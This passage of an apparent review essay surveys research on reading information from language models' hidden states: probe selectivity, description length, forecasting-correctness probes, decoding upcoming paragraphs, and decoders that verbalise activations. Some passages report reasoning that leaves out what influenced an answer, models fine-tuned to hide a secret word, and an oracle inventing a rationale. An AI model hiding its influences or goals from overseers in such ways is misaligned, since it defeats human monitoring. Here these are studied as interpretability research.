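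Suppose one probe for a yes-or-no property has an accuracy of 0.90 on the real labels and 0.70 on control labels, and another has 0.86 and 0.52. Their selectivities are 0.20 and 0.34. The second probe is better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because it can barely learn arbitrary labels, so most of its accuracy must come from how the vectors are organised.

Random control labels for whole texts have to depend on something that recurs, such as the main verb, so that every text with "rejected" gets a 1 and every text with "delayed" a 0. If each text gets its own random label, the training set doesn't help with new texts, and control accuracy will be about 50% however powerful the probe is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control labels to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning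 will succeed. Success depends on how early in the reasoning the state occurs, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUC is higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes pick up more than position.

A probe that relies on giveaway words can be highly selective, so a words-only baseline is still necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the vectors genuinely encode the property. Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy can come only from the probe. Hidden states usually carry the identity of their word, which makes random word labels easier to learn. The probe in that paper scored 94.3% on real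 labels and 74.5% on random ones, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to learn the property. Imagine that Alice knows the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small batch uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, $t_i$ labels sent after batch $i$ and $\theta_i$ the probe trained on those, the total length is

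$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of batches. Say there are 10,000 texts and a yes-or-no property. A probe that guesses costs 1 bit per label, and one that gives the right label 90% probability costs 0.15 bits. If the probe reaches that level after 100 texts, the message takes about 1,600 bits. If it needs 5,000 texts, the message takes about 5,800, although both probes end up equally accurate.

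On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov measured fairly similar accuracies for real labels (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but the message took 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative, but the message for the real labels was still much shorter (173 kilobits against 302). Description length therefore seems to be the more informative measure, and it only requires training the same probe on growing portions of the data.

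### Will the forecast come true?

Most of these controls come from work on single words. Sarfati and colleagues probed for whether a model's forecast will turn out to be correct, which is a property of the whole text that none of its words reveals. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that reinforcement learning has made better at forecasting. It gets a question, such as where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, usually with several news articles. It then writes its reasoning, an answer, and the probability that the answer is right.

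The researchers trained mean, attention and second-order probes at all 36 layers. Each probe pooled the states up to one of seven points, from the start of the reasoning to its end. They tested the probes on 3,020 answers to 302 new questions. Layers 19 to 24 worked best, and the researchers chose a second-order probe at layer 21.

This probe and the model's stated probability were about equally good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.76 for both, but the probe was better calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated a probability of around 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. Attention probes ranked the answers about as well but were overconfident.

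Probes did improve the ranking on two GLM models that had no special training for the task, raising the AUC from 0.67 to 0.77 on GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.69 to 0.78 on GLM-4.5-Air. Some of the reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which could have helped the probes. Without those cases, the gain on Air was still 0.11, but the gain on Flash fell to 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, which rules out some errors in the procedure. The probes could still have relied on the wording, because shuffling also breaks any link between wording and labels.

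It isn't clear what the probes detect. They already reached an AUC of about 0.76 on the Eternis model at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The prompt is the same for every answer to a question, so this signal can only reflect the question. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that detects whether the answer is in the articles would therefore do well without detecting anything about the forecast. Training a classifier on only the text of the prompts could check for this.

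Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe to check whether the model's written reasoning included what influenced its answer. They removed one article at a time and found 460 cases where the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, the reasoning didn't change beyond ordinary random variation, but the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107. So the hidden states reflect an influence that the reasoning leaves out, though in these cases the change in the stated probability also reveals it. When the researchers inserted a fake article instead, the model adopted the false evidence without mentioning it in only 12 of 489 questions.

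### One position or many?

Sarfati and colleagues write that pooling "recovers signal that no single position retains". If so, the vector at any one position would miss part of even this one property. They make this claim when describing their method, and their forecasting experiments don't test it because every probe in those experiments uses pooling.

In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, the selected probes read only the last token before the answer. With the ordinary Qwen3-8B, that one position held enough information for a probe to predict whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for a confidence measure based on the model's token probabilities.

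A fair comparison would train pooled and single-position probes on the same forecasts, with the same amount of data. The pooled probe might do better only because it averages out noise across many copies of the same signal. To check, one could pool two halves of the tokens separately. If each half does nearly as well as the whole, the signal is repeated. If neither does, parts of the signal are probably at different positions.

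*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives a cleaner example of a property that covers many tokens but can be read at one. Parley trained small transformers on an artificial language in which hidden symbols expand into groups of other symbols and finally into tokens. Although the transformers learned only to predict the last token of each sentence, a linear probe could recover the symbol behind a whole nine-token stretch from the state at its ninth token, from about the middle layer onwards. That symbol had only eight possible values, or 3 bits, and the network needed it to make the best predictions. An English sentence contains much more information, most of which the model doesn't need at any given moment.

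### Relations between two words

A thought relates things to one another, so a probe for a relation comes closer to capturing a thought than a probe for a topic does. Diera and Scherp (2026, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*) used word pairs such as "happy" and "sad" (opposites) or "dog" and "animal" (a narrower and a broader term). They put each pair into sentences like "The word A relates to B", averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and trained a probe to identify the relation. The test pairs shared no words with the probe's training pairs. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 74% for synonyms to 98% for opposites.

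The results also show why it matters to test probes on new templates. When the sentence became "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over layers and relations fell from 72% to 47%. The best layer still scored 92%, but Diera and Scherp chose that layer using the test scores. They conclude that the information is still present after the change of wording but the probe's readout doesn't transfer well. That seems plausible, though ideally a single readout of a thought vector would work for both wordings.

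They then reversed the two words, so that a correct probe had to switch its answer from "narrower" to "broader" or back. With Llama, accuracy dropped from 88% to 81% for one direction and from 89% to 65% for the other. A probe that ignores word order gives the same answer both times and can be right at most once, so its two accuracies can't add up to more than 100%. The measured accuracies add up to 169% and 154%. Even if the best scores for the two orders came from different layers, the averaged states almost certainly carry some information about which word was where. But in these templates, word order and role always go together, so the test can't separate them.

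### Who bit whom?

Three perfect probes on one vector could detect whether the text mentions a dog, a man and biting. All three would give a positive result for both "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". The *role-binding problem* is that a vector that holds a thought has to encode which participant has which role, and probes that detect each participant separately don't test for this.

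More probes of the same type don't help. Probes for past tense, the presence of a victim or an unpleasant event, for example, would each give the same answer for both sentences. Similarly, probes might detect Maria, a train, lateness and a negation in "Nobody told Maria the train was late" without showing whether the negation applies to the telling or the lateness.

Each probe also tests only for the property its labels record. If nobody thought to label the texts for who was bitten, even a hundred accurate probes for other properties won't show whether the hidden layers encode it.

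### A role-swap test

A test of binding needs sentences where neither the words nor their order give the answer away. Denning and colleagues' design has most of what is required, and adding the reversed passive completes it:

| Sentence | First person named | Who did the saving |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | Lawyer | Lawyer |
| The author saved the lawyer | Author | Author |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Author | Lawyer |
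| The lawyer was saved by the author | Lawyer | Author |

The events should be equally plausible both ways round. "The doctor treated the patient" won't do, because a reader can guess the roles.

A probe trained to answer "Was it the lawyer?" might learn something specific to lawyers. It is better to let the reader take the vector $v$ and the name of a candidate, and score how well they fit:

$$s(n) = e_n^\top W v$$

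Here $e_n$ is the model's input embedding of the noun $n$, and $W$ is a trained matrix that is the same for all sentences. The reader picks whichever of the two people has the higher score. Because $W$ isn't tied to particular nouns, one can train it on some nouns and verbs and test it on others. A full $W$ would have millions of entries, so it makes sense to restrict it to a low rank and train it on thousands of sentences.

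The score to report is how often the reader gets all four sentences of a set right. Random guessing does this for one set in 16 on average. A reader that uses only which words are present never does, because the two active sentences contain the same words, as do the two passive ones, so it gives the same answer to both sentences in each pair and gets one wrong. A reader that always picks the first person mentioned also never gets all four right. A linear reader will fail too if $v$ encodes the order of the names and whether the sentence is passive as separate components, because the right answer depends on their combination and the reader can only add them up. If the linear reader succeeds, the model has already combined them. A probe with a hidden layer could combine them itself, which is a good reason not to use one here.

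The test set should also include a sentence pattern that never occurred in the probe's training data, such as "It was the lawyer who saved the author". The baselines should apply the same probe to the average of the raw token embeddings and to the states of an untrained transformer.

Success at the full stop would show that one vector binds two people to their roles in a simple event. To support the claim of a thought vector, probes at the same layer and position would also need to recover what is negated and which event came first, in sentences that combine roles, negation and event order in ways absent from their training data.

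## Decoding text the model has not yet written

Researchers can often decode the topic of the next paragraph from a language model's hidden states at a paragraph break, but they can recover much less of its specific content. The information they have recovered may also be mostly the topic of the text so far, which the next paragraph usually shares, rather than a plan for new text.

### A few tokens ahead

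A transformer predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether that state also encodes later tokens. For example, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". It predicts "New" from the state at "in", and the test is whether that state already encodes "York" as well.

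Pal and colleagues tried several ways to read later tokens from a hidden state. The simplest was a linear map from the state to the scores for a later token. Another used GPT-J itself: they moved the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", where it replaced the last token's state at the same layer, and let the model continue. The best method replaced the handwritten prompt with ten vectors, trained separately for each layer so that GPT-J's predictions after the transplant matched its original ones.

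With the trained prompt, GPT-J predicted the token after next with about 48% accuracy, while a table of which word tends to follow which reached 20.1%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas for the immediate next token it peaked in the last layer. The linear maps did much worse. When the context ended in a token of four or more characters, they scored about 24% at layer 14, against 52% for the trained prompt. A linear map therefore cannot recover most of this information about later tokens.

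The 48% accuracy may overstate how much the transplanted state encodes about later tokens. Pal and colleagues used teacher forcing, so when GPT-J predicts "York" in the new prompt, it has the word "New" as well as the transplanted state. They also sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. Accuracy on the token after next was 26% where the model was less than 30% confident in the next token, and 95% where it was more than 90% confident. The baseline, a table of word pairs, is also weak. For the recovery test, one would keep the trained prompt and the teacher forcing but transplant a state from a different text.

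The experiments covered four tokens, including the next one. That is enough for a name or a stock phrase, but a thought usually takes more tokens to express.

### From one token to a paragraph

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) tried the transplant on longer text in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*. They transplanted the states of the paragraph break, a single token made of two newline characters, into a new context and found that these states carried significant information about the next paragraph of the original text. In a follow-up, *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information the states carried.

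For the follow-up, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated roughly a million texts containing about 10 million paragraphs. Each prompt specified a kind of text, a title, a few topics and a length. The researchers saved the residual stream at paragraph breaks and tried to recover the next paragraph from it in two ways.

*Continuation ParaScope* needs no training. It gives the same model only a start-of-text token and a paragraph break, replaces the states at the break with the saved ones in every layer, and lets the model generate up to 128 tokens. Anything in the output that is specific to the original text has to come from the states at this one position. The method is related to Patchscopes, which the next section covers.

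*TAE ParaScope* (for "text autoencoder") trains a linear map to predict, from the saved states, the vector that SONAR, a separate network, would assign to the coming paragraph. SONAR's decoder then turns the predicted vector into text. The map's input is the 24 vectors that attention and the feed-forward network add to the residual stream in the last 12 layers. Each vector has 3,072 dimensions, and the map has about 75 million weights. Pochinkov and colleagues trained it on 100,000 samples. A version with a hidden layer did not do noticeably better.

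Neither method passes the strict size test, because both read many layers at one position, so even perfect recovery wouldn't show that a single hidden state holds the next paragraph.

### SONAR

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) reuses the single-vector bottleneck of the 2014 translation networks, this time with transformers. Its encoder processes a sentence in any of 200 languages and averages the output vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The decoder writes a sentence from that vector alone, in the same language or another.

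They trained it mainly on translation, with small extra loss terms for repairing corrupted sentences and for giving a sentence and its translation similar vectors. When they also trained it to copy its input, with full weight, the vectors stored wording better, and the reconstruction score rose from 28.6 BLEU with translation alone to 94.6. But the vectors stored meaning less well, and the encoder failed to match 15.9% of sentences with their translations, up from 1.3%.

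The final version preserves meaning but changes some of the wording. In one long test sentence, a professor and "chair" of a medical division "cautioned" that some research was still in its "early days". The decoder's reconstruction from the vector kept the names and institutions but changed the quoted words to "chairman", "warned" and "early stages". A SONAR vector is therefore a sensible target for recovering a thought when its exact words don't matter.

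But the decoder is also a language model, and Duquenne and colleagues caution that it may fill in information missing from the vector. If the linear map predicts an only roughly correct vector, the decoder can still turn it into a fluent paragraph with invented details.

### How much came through

Pochinkov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the recovered and original paragraphs. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade how well the subject and details matched.

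In the blind baseline, the model continues from the empty input without any transplant. Other baselines add the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the true paragraph to the empty input, excluding paragraphs where these tokens would reveal more than half the text. Two comparisons give an upper reference point. In one, the model generates the paragraph again with all the preceding text available, and in the other, SONAR encodes and decodes the true paragraph.

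| Method | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least basic shared details | At least moderate shared details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Five true tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Ten true tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Written again with full context | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |
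| Encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 | – | – | – |

A dash marks a score that Pochinkov and colleagues show only in a chart. The grades for subject are lenient, because history and archaeology count as related. The highest realistic score for the coming paragraph is 0.82, because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

Both methods clearly beat the blind baseline. The linear map is better at recovering the subject, and the transplant recovers more specific details, though neither recovers many. With another embedder, the linear map scored 0.51, the transplant 0.33 and the five-token baseline 0.44, so the transplant's performance depends more on the measure than the linear map's does.

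Pochinkov and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to seeing five or more future tokens. This measure is imprecise, because five tokens can reveal almost nothing about a paragraph or almost everything. One of their paragraphs begins "In conclusion, the concept", and another begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is". They also point out that text embedders give extra weight to the first few tokens, which would favor the baselines that start with the true opening.

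Their randomly chosen examples show how the two methods fail. For the migraine paragraph, the linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about managing migraine symptoms, while the transplant produced one about the importance of sleep. The other paragraph went on to discuss meritocracy, but with the transplant the model wrote "In conclusion, the concept of" and then discussed nothingness instead. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the linear map produced one about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the transplant produced a conference report with the year, place and field left blank.

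In these cases, the transplanted states preserved what kind of paragraph came next but lost its subject, even though the linear map could often recover the subject from the same position. Perhaps the model normally gets the subject by attending to earlier tokens, which the empty input doesn't have, and makes little use of the information about it stored at the paragraph break.

The receiving prompt also influences what a transplant produces. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes transplanting hidden states from a model's written reasoning into another prompt. This most often produced only a final answer, which the paper attributes largely to the receiving prompt's bias towards short numeric answers.

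### Outlines of whole documents

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the entire text before the model had written any of it. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama summarise each finished text in a few bullet points and used SONAR to turn the summary into a vector. They then trained the same kind of linear map to predict this vector from the states at the newline after the prompt.

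The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the reference. An outline about student loans was decoded as "1st Grade School Expenditure" followed by many repetitions of "Increased Expenditure". Another, about the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as one about dinosaurs.

The result suggests that the model has no detailed outline at this point, or none that a linear map can recover. But SONAR is built for sentences and may represent a numbered list with sub-points poorly. Encoding and decoding the true outlines with SONAR would show how much of the lost detail is due to SONAR itself. The matching subjects are weak evidence of an outline, because the prompt had already given the title and the topics.

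### Which layers, and when

To find out which layers matter, Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model to write one paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved the hidden states at the paragraph break from both runs and combined them, taking layers 1 to $K$ from one run and the rest from the other. They inserted each combination into an empty input and checked which topic the model wrote about as $K$ changed.

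In this 42-layer model, switching any of the first 25 layers changed similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, at 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer added a jump of about 0.1, probably because it directly determines the first word. This suggests that most of the information about the next topic is at 60% to 80% of the model's depth, but the test used only one pair of topics.

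They then examined when the next topic appears, using Gemma-2-9B, which has separate tokens for the full stop and the paragraph break where Llama 3 merges them. They generated pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, and transplanted the states from each of the ten tokens on either side of the break. Over 20 pairs, the similarity of the resulting text to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

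Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model is relatively myopic and forms its plan for a paragraph just in time. The transplant is a poor test of myopia because it shows only what the model would write next, which in the middle of the blockchain paragraph is more about blockchain. The states there could also encode that Mayan architecture comes next, and the transplant would not reveal it. A better test would be to train a linear map to predict the next paragraph from the states at those earlier tokens.

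The second part has more support. The researchers also replaced tokens near the true break with an artificial break. In this test, an artificial break five tokens before the true one raised the similarity to the second paragraph to 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens and 0.62 at the true break. So a break seems able to trigger retrieval of the next topic, although the effect varied a lot between tokens and the researchers say that it doesn't occur in general.

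"Retrieval" is probably a better word for this than "planning". In the layer test, the prompt stated the second topic, so the model didn't have to choose it, only to bring it to the position just before it was used.

### Plan or topic?

ParaScopes defines planning as information about future content that someone can decode before the model writes it. By this definition, a model that only tracks the current topic is planning. If it has written three paragraphs about migraines, the fourth will probably be about migraines too, so any vector that encodes "migraines" predicts the fourth paragraph's content better than chance.

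The blind baseline doesn't rule this out, because it removes the preceding text along with the hidden states. The missing control would receive an embedding of the preceding text but none of the model's internal states. One could encode the prompt and the earlier paragraphs with SONAR, train a map from those vectors to the next paragraph's vector, and compare its score with that of TAE ParaScope. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) describes a similar network, which predicts the SONAR vector of the next sentence from those of the earlier sentences.

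An exploratory forum post, *Using Base LCM to Monitor LLMs*, comes close to this control. It uses a model that works on sentence embeddings to predict a language model's next paragraphs. The best of four architectures reached a cosine similarity of 0.53, close to the 0.55 obtained from hidden states, but the two scores may come from different embedders and texts, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the post makes it plausible that much of the ParaScopes result could be achieved without access to the model's internals.

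The quantity to measure is the conditional version of usable information, with a text embedding $T$ as the baseline, the hidden state $h$ as the vector and the next paragraph $Y$ as the content:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T, h)$$

The readers have to be limited here because the model computes $h$ from the text. A reader with unlimited computing power and the full text could simulate the model, so it would gain nothing from $h$. The model itself is a powerful reader, and with the full text it scored 0.82, far more than anything decoded from the break. A positive result for limited readers would mean that the model had already done some of the computation needed to get from the text to the next paragraph.

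Shannon information doesn't help either. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole answer, so a last hidden state that identifies the prompt already contains all the Shannon information in the answer.

Another check, which needs no new training, is to compare the vector that the linear map predicts with the true next paragraph and with other paragraphs from the same document. If the vector is about equally close to all of them, the map has found only the document's topic. If it is reliably closest to the next paragraph, the hidden states contain information specific to that paragraph. The paragraphs should all be of the same kind, since otherwise the map could succeed just by predicting the kind of paragraph, such as a conclusion.

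Prompts that leave a choice open would make a harder test. Suppose a prompt tells the model to write about an animal of its choice, and the model generates 100 continuations from the same state by ordinary random sampling. If the continuations are about 30 different animals, the state can't have contained the choice. If 95 are about otters and nothing in the prompt suggests otters, the state carries at least a strong preference, and one can test whether a decoder finds it.

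### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A hidden state can contain information specific to the coming text even if the model didn't compute it to help produce that text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for such information in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* With *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position that is useless for the next token but will help with later ones. With *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. For example, identifying a text as a recipe helps predict both the next word and most of the words in the next paragraph.

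The two explanations correspond to different parts of the training signal. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ its expected error at position $j$. The gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$. Those with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to reduce errors at later positions, and only they can train the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues therefore trained *myopic* models without the $j > i$ terms. Later positions could still attend to earlier ones, but training never adjusted the earlier computations to improve later predictions. The performance gap between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

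They first built a task that requires computing something before it is needed. At each position the model gets a random number $x_n$ and usually has to return it, but occasionally it has to return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this by computing the sine of each number when it arrives, even though that position doesn't need it, and adding the sines up later. The model learned this solution with ordinary training. Even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so that about 90% of the sines were never used, its normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

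On natural language, the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the benefit of context. In this small model, nearly everything useful that one position provides to later ones could be breadcrumbs.

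When they repeated the comparison on Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size, and they consider it no longer negligible at the top of that range. Today's largest models are far bigger, so they may well pre-cache more. The experiment also used sequences of 64 tokens, which leave little room for planning a paragraph, so it provides little evidence about planning at that length.

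Breadcrumbs count as much as pre-caching if the question is only whether a hidden state contains the coming thought. But they make it less likely that the state contains the whole thought, because they consist of whatever information helps predict one token, and the topic and kind of text are often enough for that.

### Predicting features of the whole answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of the prompt to predict six features of the answer before the model had written any of it. The features were the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer would be correct, and whether its stance on a claim would match the facts. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer, and the models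 always picked the most probable next token.

The probes predicted all six features better than chance in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on one dataset also worked to some extent on another for the same task, such as a different collection of maths problems. Dong and colleagues also tested models of up to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models for the structural and content features tested, but model size didn't predict the results across families.

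A classifier that sees only the prompt's text could partly predict most of these features, just as it could partly predict the topic of the next paragraph. For example, a hard maths problem needs more steps, and a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date. Comparing the results with chance doesn't show how much such a classifier could predict. *PreMaQ* (2026) predicts how maintainable a model's code will be from the model's states at the last prompt token, and it also needs to be compared with a text-only classifier.

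The multiple-choice task is better evidence. A small probe can't answer questions about everyday situations by itself, so if it predicts which of five options the model will choose, the model has probably worked out much of its answer before it starts writing its explanation. The choice is content that precedes the text, but it amounts to at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, and the probe doesn't recover the explanation.

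Dong and colleagues also followed two of the features while the model was writing. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that the model begins with an overview, then works more locally, and represents the text's direction more clearly near the end. But they had trained the probes on the states at the end of the prompt, so the dip could instead mean that the same information takes a different form in the middle of an answer. Retraining the probes at each point would test this.

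When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions. Estimates from the base models, which have had no training in following instructions, had almost no correlation with the true length. The information was in the hidden states, but the models couldn't report it, which is the third sense of "inaccessible" distinguished earlier. They may not use it either, since Dong and colleagues leave open whether these states influence what the model writes.

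### How far ahead depends on the task

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's hidden states into discrete codes and measures how much the codes reveal about tokens at increasing distances ahead. On text from an artificial grammar, the information fell off steadily after the next few tokens, while on path-finding problems it stayed comparatively high for later tokens. This makes sense because the first step of a path is right only if the rest leads to the goal, so the model has to work out some of the later steps to predict the first. Rhyming verse, which a later section covers, similarly constrains the words before the rhyme. Ordinary prose rarely constrains earlier words this way, which may be why researchers have found so little detail about the upcoming text at paragraph breaks.

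A model can also prepare for an answer before the position where it will write that answer contains the content. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traces how a model that processes both images and text produces a one-letter answer. Replacing the state at a single text token changed the answer only when that token was the word for a shape or the colon. From layer 23 to layer 29, the colon's state held a pointer that other parts of the model then used to look up the letter. The letter itself appeared in the colon's state only from layer 30. A decoder applied to that state at layer 24 might therefore find no letter, even though replacing the state at that layer changed the answer in 78.6% of cases.

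## Translating a hidden state into a written description

The decoders in the last section produce text that the model might write next. Other methods describe the hidden state, saying for instance that it comes from a comic verse about an animal and that a rhyme is due. The most ambitious of them turn one hidden state into a few short paragraphs of English, from which a second network can reconstruct 60% to 80% of the hidden state's variance. These descriptions get the theme of a text right more often than its details. It is harder to tell how much of a description came from the hidden state, because the language model that writes it can fill in what is missing.

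### Patchscopes

Future Lens and ParaScopes both transplant a hidden state into another prompt and let the model continue. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general method for finding out what information a hidden state contains. For example, to test whether the state at "France" encodes the country's capital, a researcher puts it in place of the X in "The capital of X is". The researcher can choose the prompt, the position and the layer. The method needs no training if the state goes back into the same model, but using a different model requires training a map from the first model's states to the second's. On 12 tasks about facts and common sense, Patchscopes did significantly better than trained probes in six and about as well in five.

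The method can also show how a state changes across layers. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", it first produced "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression", and described Alexander himself only at later layers. The model apparently needs several layers to combine the words of the name in one vector.

Researchers can check such answers against what they already know about the words in the text, but a correct answer doesn't show that the vector contained it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the transplant can add information. The state at "France" may identify only the country, in which case the receiving model supplies "Paris" from its own weights. The transplanted vector is, however, the only information the receiving model gets from the original prompt.

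The model has also not been trained to handle a foreign hidden state in the middle of a prompt, so its answers may be poor even when the vector is informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents LatentQA as the remedy, a method that trains the model to interpret these inserted states.

### Training a model to answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about a target model's hidden states. To make the training data, a proprietary language model writes an instruction, such as telling an assistant to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about the behavior to expect. The target model processes a conversation under this instruction, and the decoder learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the hidden states. In some examples the decoder gets only the states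 from the conversation itself, so it must infer the instruction from its effect on later tokens. The answers are easy to check because the researchers have the instruction. It is less clear whether the skill carries over to other kinds of question.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make the decoder generalize by training it on more varied data, about a million examples. They kept the questions about instructions and added seven yes-or-no tasks, such as "Is this sentiment positive?". They also trained the decoder to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the tokens whose states it received. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

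Their decoder, the activation oracle, receives each vector $v$ at a placeholder token. After an early layer, they add $v$ to the placeholder's own state $h$, rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle gets the direction of $v$ but not its length, so it can accept vectors from different layers, or even the difference between two vectors.

In one test, the answer was in neither the text nor the oracle's training. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about a secret word such as "moon" without ever using it. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the original Gemma, gave it states from the fine-tuned copies and asked for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The main result used the states of the whole prompt,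 but they found that a single token's state could work better, so one vector can hold readable information about something the text never mentions.

The 79% of wrong answers are a problem in practice because the oracle wasn't trained to express uncertainty and usually gives an answer even when it has little information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores of similar oracles by up to 10%. A question also suggests what a plausible answer would look like. When the researchers asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names.

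### Natural language autoencoders

Questions with known answers cover only a small part of what a hidden state might contain, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, check a description against the hidden state itself. They use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a network that compresses the hidden state into English text and then rebuilds the hidden state from that text.

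An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* has a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token. The hidden state $h$ from layer $\ell$ of the target model replaces this token's embedding, and the verbaliser writes a description $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* keeps only the first $\ell$ layers. It processes $z$, and a trained matrix and constant vector turn its state at the last token into an estimate $\hat{h}$ of $h$. The reconstructor has no access to $h$ or to the text that $h$ came from.

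The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the loss from always guessing the average state $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right], \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

If the states have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the estimates have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$.

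The first of two training stages is a warm start on summaries. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, ending with the role of the final token. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to predict the state from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

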